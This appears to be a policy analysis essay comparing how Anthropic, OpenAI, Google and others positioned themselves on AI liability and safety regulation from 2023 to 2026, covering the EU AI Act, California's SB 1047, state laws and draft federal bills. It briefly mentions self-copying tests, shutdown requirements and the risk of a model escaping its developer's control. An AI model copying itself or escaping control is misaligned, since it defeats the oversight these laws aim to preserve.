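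In July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the same Senate subcommittee for strict rules on developers. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, Amodei (2023) called for requiring new models to pass safety tests during training and again before release, and for requiring frontier developers to meet stringent cybersecurity standards. He accepted that this could slow AI development substantially and said that a slowdown might be necessary. His main concern was biological weapons. A six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts had found that existing models could supply some of the hard-to-find steps in causing biological harm, though incompletely and unreliably. He thought there was a substantial risk that models could fill in the rest within two or three years.

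National security would come first in these tests, but Amodei said they could also cover bias, privacy, child safety and other concerns. If the developer had to test for bias, it might find the problem with applicants' surnames before any bank used the model. Microsoft's licence conditions would have left that testing to the bank.

Amodei proposed no duties for deployers, but this doesn't mean that Anthropic had changed its mind about them within a few weeks. Anthropic's complaint about developers' liability was part of its answer to NTIA's question about whether some accountability rules might hold back innovation. The Senate hearing was about principles for regulation in general, and Amodei chose to spend most of his written statement on national security.

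### Google: whoever is closest to the user

Google's June 2023 comment to NTIA was mainly about which agencies should regulate AI. Google opposed a new department for AI and preferred a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, in which a central body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology would advise the regulators that already oversee each industry.

In February 2024, NTIA asked for comment on open-weight models. Google argued in its *Response to Request for Comment* (2024), submitted the following month, that the party closest to the product's end use should usually be liable for misuse, because the developer of an open model can't verify what people do with it.

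The developer would still have work to do before release. Google gave its own Gemma models as an example. It had fine-tuned them to behave badly to find out how dangerous someone else could make them, and had tested whether they could help with weapons or hacking, or copy themselves. It had also published a description of the models and a set of tools for using them safely. Google suggested that developers first offer their most capable models through something like an API, and release the weights only after a long period without a major safety incident. It expected some future models to be too dangerous for open release.

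These are serious precautions, but Google's reasoning about liability excuses the developer for lacking control over the model, when the developer gave up that control by choosing to release the weights. Google warned that this choice is irreversible and that bad actors can fine-tune an open model for malicious purposes. If giving up control reduces a company's liability, companies have an incentive to choose the riskier kind of release. Google wanted "frameworks" to ensure that developers followed good safety practices first, but it didn't say what should happen to a developer that failed to follow them. The rule also leaves victims without compensation when the person closest to the end use is a criminal who can't be found or has no money.

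Google extended the argument beyond open-weight models. It wanted NTIA to explore placing liability closest to the end use "especially" for open models, which implies that the rule might cover others too. It also said that suppliers of multipurpose AI systems in general are poorly placed to assess the risks of a particular deployment because they can't verify how customers use their systems, though they could provide general information and guidance for the uses they foresaw.

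The argument is much weaker for a model behind an API. Elsewhere in the same document, Google explained that an API lets the developer limit how much people use the model, filter its outputs and update these controls as it learns more. It added that developers can find and fix known weaknesses more easily in a closed model. Google is right that the bank should assess the risks of its own deployment. But the developer of the bank's model can still correct the model or cut off the bank's access. It therefore has far more control than a developer whose model has already been downloaded, and it should bear more of the liability.

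Google left the question of liability open in its 2023 and 2026 policy papers, so its 2024 submission gives a better idea of what the company wanted.

### New questions in 2025

In 2023, NTIA asked how outsiders could tell whether AI systems were trustworthy. In early 2025, the Trump administration asked for ideas on how its AI Action Plan could strengthen America's lead in AI without burdening companies. The companies' answers differed at least partly because the questions did, so a different answer doesn't necessarily mean that a company had changed its views.

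In its March 2025 submission to the Trump administration, Google argued that developers often have little visibility into, or control over, how others use their models, and it did not limit this argument to open-weight models. Google had already made the broader argument in 2024, under the Biden administration, so the change of administration can't explain it, and Google's position probably hadn't changed.

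Anthropic's submission the same month was mainly about national security. The company asked for tighter controls on chip exports, better security at AI labs and a stronger government capacity to test models for dangerous abilities. Amodei had raised all three subjects in his 2023 testimony, but he had wanted to require developers' models to pass tests, while the 2025 submission put more weight on the government's own ability to run them.

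OpenAI's position changed the most. On 8 May 2025, according to press reports, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing models would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. Two years earlier, he had wanted the most capable models to need a license from an agency and to pass specific tests before release.

Altman had already raised the worry about falling behind in 2023. When Welch asked him about the perils of an agency, he began with the danger that it would slow American companies down and let China or someone else move faster. He then treated this as a risk to manage while setting up a licensing system, but in 2025 he treated it as a reason to reject approval before release. The audience may explain part of the change, since the 2025 hearing was about winning a race with China and the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz,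 was hostile to heavy regulation. It probably does not explain all of it, because Altman could have again proposed the narrow licence he described in 2023, which would have covered only a handful of companies, and still told the committee that everyone else should be free to build.

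## What the firms did when laws were at stake

In June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate to require licences, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to lighten the EU's AI Act. As in the bank example, the dispute was over who carries the duties when a company builds something risky on someone else's general-purpose model.

### Is a general-purpose model high-risk?

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, put the heaviest duties on the provider of a "high-risk" system. Whether a system was high-risk depended on its intended use, and the listed uses included judging people's creditworthiness. A general-purpose model has no particular intended use, so its developer might have had no duties under the draft, even if many banks built credit-scoring systems on the model.

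During 2022, EU lawmakers looked for ways to close this gap, and some proposals would have treated general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves. OpenAI objected in a white paper it sent to officials that September, which TIME later obtained. It argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system, although people could put its abilities to high-risk uses. According to TIME, Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to put the strictest duties on companies that deliberately applied AI to a risky use. Unlike the evidence for OpenAI's request, the evidence for their private lobbying is mostly second-hand, though it fits the policy paper Google published in May 2023, which tied its extra rules to intended uses.

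None of this quite contradicts Altman's testimony, since he wanted America to require licences only for future models more capable than those already on sale. But OpenAI had earlier asked Europe for lighter rules on the products it was selling.

In April 2023, the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often hostile to the industry, answered the companies with a policy brief signed by more than 50 experts and institutions. The signatories argued that a developer's choices about data and design carry over into every product built on the model, and that downstream companies usually can't undo them. They also warned against letting developers escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer. In December 2022, EU governments had agreed on a version of the AI Act that exempted developers who, in good faith, excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions.

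The companies' position was also reasonable, because the high-risk rules require a provider to manage the risks of a system's intended purpose, and a developer can't do that for purposes it doesn't know about. Writing different duties for models was the better answer, and the EU did roughly that. OpenAI told TIME that it supported a separate category for foundation models.

Under the final act, in force since August 2024, the developer of a general-purpose model must document the model and tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do. The developer must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk," and the developer must also test the model, reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents.

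Under the EU act, a bank that builds a lending assistant on a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a high-risk system as well as its deployer. It has to manage risks, test the assistant, arrange human oversight, keep logs, and assess the effects on people's rights before using it. The model's developer owes the bank documentation even if it never had lending in mind. This duty mostly closes a gap in Colorado's law, although the EU act exempts many open-source models.

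The developer's duties began to apply in August 2025. The high-risk rules were due a year later, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for systems like the bank's. All four companies have signed a code of practice that explains how developers can comply. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the code is voluntary, but that the Commission has said it will focus enforcement on whether signatories follow it.

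The EU did much less about compensation. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and dropped it in 2025. A revised directive on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software and can make the maker of a faulty component liable along with the maker of the product. It provides compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not compensate an applicant who was refused a loan.

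### SB 1047: who answers for a modified model?

California's Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, was the first serious American test of what the companies had said in 2023. In its final form, it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, and it didn't require a licence. Before training such a model, the developer would have to secure it against theft, make sure it could be shut down completely, and write a safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer would have to test whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage, and take reasonable care to prevent one. Outside auditors would check compliance every year, and the developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

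The bill also set a threshold for when responsibility passed to another company. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became its developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. If the bank spent $50,000 training a covered model on its loan files, the original developer would still have to take reasonable care that the modified model didn't enable a catastrophe. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the EU act use a proportion instead. A company that modifies a model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the two computing thresholds are almost the same. For one trained with ten times as many, the European threshold is about eleven times as high as California's.

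This rule bothered developers of open-weight models most. That spring, Google had proposed putting liability closest to the end use. For catastrophic harm, the rule did nearly the opposite, unless a later company did enough expensive work to count as a developer itself. This makes sense for catastrophes because a bank doesn't know how to test a model for bioweapons knowledge, and society can't safely wait for it to learn.

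In a July 2024 letter to Wiener, Anthropic said it would support the bill if he removed the state's power to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred and dropped plans for a new agency. Under its proposal, companies would write and publish their own safety plans, and if a catastrophe followed, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the company was liable. Anthropic thought the science of AI safety was too young for officials to prescribe the details.

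That concern was fair, but Shavell's problem of injurers who can't pay is worst for catastrophes, because a mass-casualty attack could cost far more than any AI start-up was worth. The letter is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's testimony a year earlier, when he asked the US Senate to make models pass safety tests before release. Anthropic may have trusted a federal regulator more than a Californian one, but it was asking the state to give up much of what he had recommended.

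Legislators accepted much of what Anthropic wanted. They dropped the proposed agency from the bill and barred the attorney general from seeking penalties unless harm had occurred or was imminent. Amodei did not quite endorse the bill, but he wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a letter the same day. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government. Wiener replied that the letter didn't criticize a single provision. Google also opposed the bill. Microsoft doesn't seem to have taken a public position in its own name, although the bill had much in common with the company's 2023 plan. Both included a computing threshold, a means of shutting models down,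 and a requirement that data center operators know who is buying large amounts of computing power.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. IBM had made the same case to the Senate for regulating how AI is used, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had made it in Brussels.

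Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, with Anthropic's support. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic said responsible labs already did both voluntarily.

### Illinois: a shield for developers

New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them, like California's, as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Amodei says Anthropic supported all three laws. The fight over another Illinois bill, SB 3444, was more revealing. WIRED reported in April 2026 that the bill would have protected frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in damage. The protection would have covered only developers that published safety and transparency reports and did not cause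 the harm intentionally or recklessly.

OpenAI supported the bill, and a spokesperson told WIRED that it would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, which its head of state policy called a "get-out-of-jail-free card."

The shield would have covered only developers. If a utility used a model to run its grid and the model's mistake caused a billion-dollar blackout, a merely careless developer could have used its published reports as a defense, leaving the victims to sue the utility. This is hard to reconcile with the shared responsibility that Altman proposed to Durbin in 2023, since the shield would have excused only one of the parties, and only when the damage was enormous.

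OpenAI's support for the Illinois legislation also weakens its main stated reason for opposing SB 1047, which was that frontier safety should be left to the federal government. By that reasoning, Illinois shouldn't have legislated on it either. More plausibly, OpenAI will accept state laws that are similar to one another and place little burden on it.

### Massachusetts: a review every 120 days

The companies split again in the summer of 2026. In July the Massachusetts Senate passed a provision that would have independent evaluators review leading developers' models for catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days. The evaluators would assess a model's dangers independently of the developer's safety framework. Ryan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the findings would be public, but the state couldn't use them to halt AI development. The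 law Illinois enacted, SB 315, requires an outside audit only once a year, mainly to check whether a developer follows its own rules and makes the required disclosures.

Anthropic and OpenAI both took positions on the record. Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country." OpenAI's head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, told Ryan that he preferred the Illinois model. He compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart every few months. OpenAI also warned that reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could defend against the attacks lawmakers feared. *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, a press account in The Information, is the source for Google's opposition.

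Fowler's comparison better supports the other side, because an inspector who checks only whether owners have followed their own maintenance plans will miss a badly designed engine. Fowler's worry about delay is more serious, since good evaluators are scarce and a review takes up the time of the engineers who know the model best. But the state couldn't hold back a model's release because of a bad review, so any delay would come from the work itself or from fear of the publicity.

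Anthropic risked less than its rivals by backing a binding rule, because it soon voluntarily gave outside evaluators access like that of its employees. Its support was still a real change from 2024, when it wanted California to enforce nothing until harm had occurred.

The provision may not become law, because it is part of an economic development bill whose House version has no AI rules (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). If negotiators don't agree by 5 January 2027, the bill lapses.

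### Anthropic writes a federal bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) quotes the company as saying the bill represented the proposals in its Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) had published in June. The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would publish a risk report every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of each report.

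Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block the release or use of a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The draft was weaker than the June framework on several points.

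| Issue | June framework | October draft | Cimino's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the evaluators | Government publishes standards and explores licensing | Evaluators register and certify themselves | States should keep a role in setting standards |
| Who can stop a model | Several options, including an agency acting directly | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it | Courts should act fast in an emergency, and the burden of proof shouldn't make the power useless |
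| State laws | Override them only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Override state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Anthropic will rewrite this part |

The last row is the most damaging because, by the framework's own test, a federal law this weak shouldn't have overridden any state law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the draft would never have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could have tightened the rules later. He compares the draft unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July that would license evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that under Anthropic's version evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

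Critics also disliked the draft's rules for how a court would decide. The judge would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noticed that the draft didn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Hashim, though, found that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including better rules on security and on models that escape containment.

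Hashim and Mowshowitz both think Anthropic was protecting itself from the government. This inference is reasonable, given the government's export-control order against Anthropic that June. Anthropic may have had good reason to fear arbitrary orders, but the remedy it proposed was too weak. The June framework contains a better one. In an emergency, the agency could impose a temporary block, which would lapse unless a court upheld it within a set period.

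It is unclear how far the draft reflects the views of Anthropic's leaders. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Amodei said on 7 December that congressional offices had asked for the text, that he hadn't read it, and that his team had gone further than intended. But Cimino had already defended parts of it in public, and his defense is better evidence of the company's position than the draft itself.

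The framework and the published terms of the draft give deployers few duties. The framework requires developers to report critical incidents within 15 days of discovering them, but a utility that noticed its model behaving dangerously would have no duty to tell the developer or anyone else. Anthropic would leave existing law in place for everyday harms. The draft would leave state civil-rights laws in force, and Cimino said it would preserve state courts' role in deciding liability. The bank would therefore still face discrimination claims, and the courts would still have to decide the developer's share of liability.

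### Amodei's speed limit

Six weeks after the leak, with Democrats about to take control of Congress, Amodei published a broader outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators working inside the labs. He would also let the government block risky training, and would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

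The outline goes further than the October draft, which let the government block only a model's release or use, and is much closer to Amodei's 2023 testimony. As a first step, Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day waiting period, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026). That is a modest sacrifice compared with 60 or 90 days, but Anthropic made it without knowing whether its competitors would follow.

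None of the five principles gives a duty to a company like the bank. The waiting period does regulate a use of AI, but it applies when a lab uses its newest model to work on the next one, so the developer is also the deployer. This duty is one of the easier ones to assign because there is no company further down the chain to blame.

### A duty of care in the Senate

In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different federal bill. The bill had no published text for companies to support or oppose, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed aides and a lobbyist who spoke to Reuters. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays that developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic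 risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

The standard resembles the reasonable care that SB 1047 would have required, but the Senate bill would override state AI laws. Under the bill, the government would block a model first and the developer could then challenge the decision in federal court, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to win in court first. If the case took three months, a dangerous model would be off the market for that time under the Senate bill but could still be in use under Anthropic's draft, unless the judge issued an emergency order. If the government wrongly blocked a safe model, its developer would lose three months of sales, and the banks and hospitals that relied on it would have to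 find a replacement.

In 2023 Anthropic told NTIA that companies deploying AI have a duty of care. The senators' version would apply to the developer and leave the deployer to existing law. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by other senators to go further, making companies that make or use advanced models civilly and criminally liable when someone misuses one.
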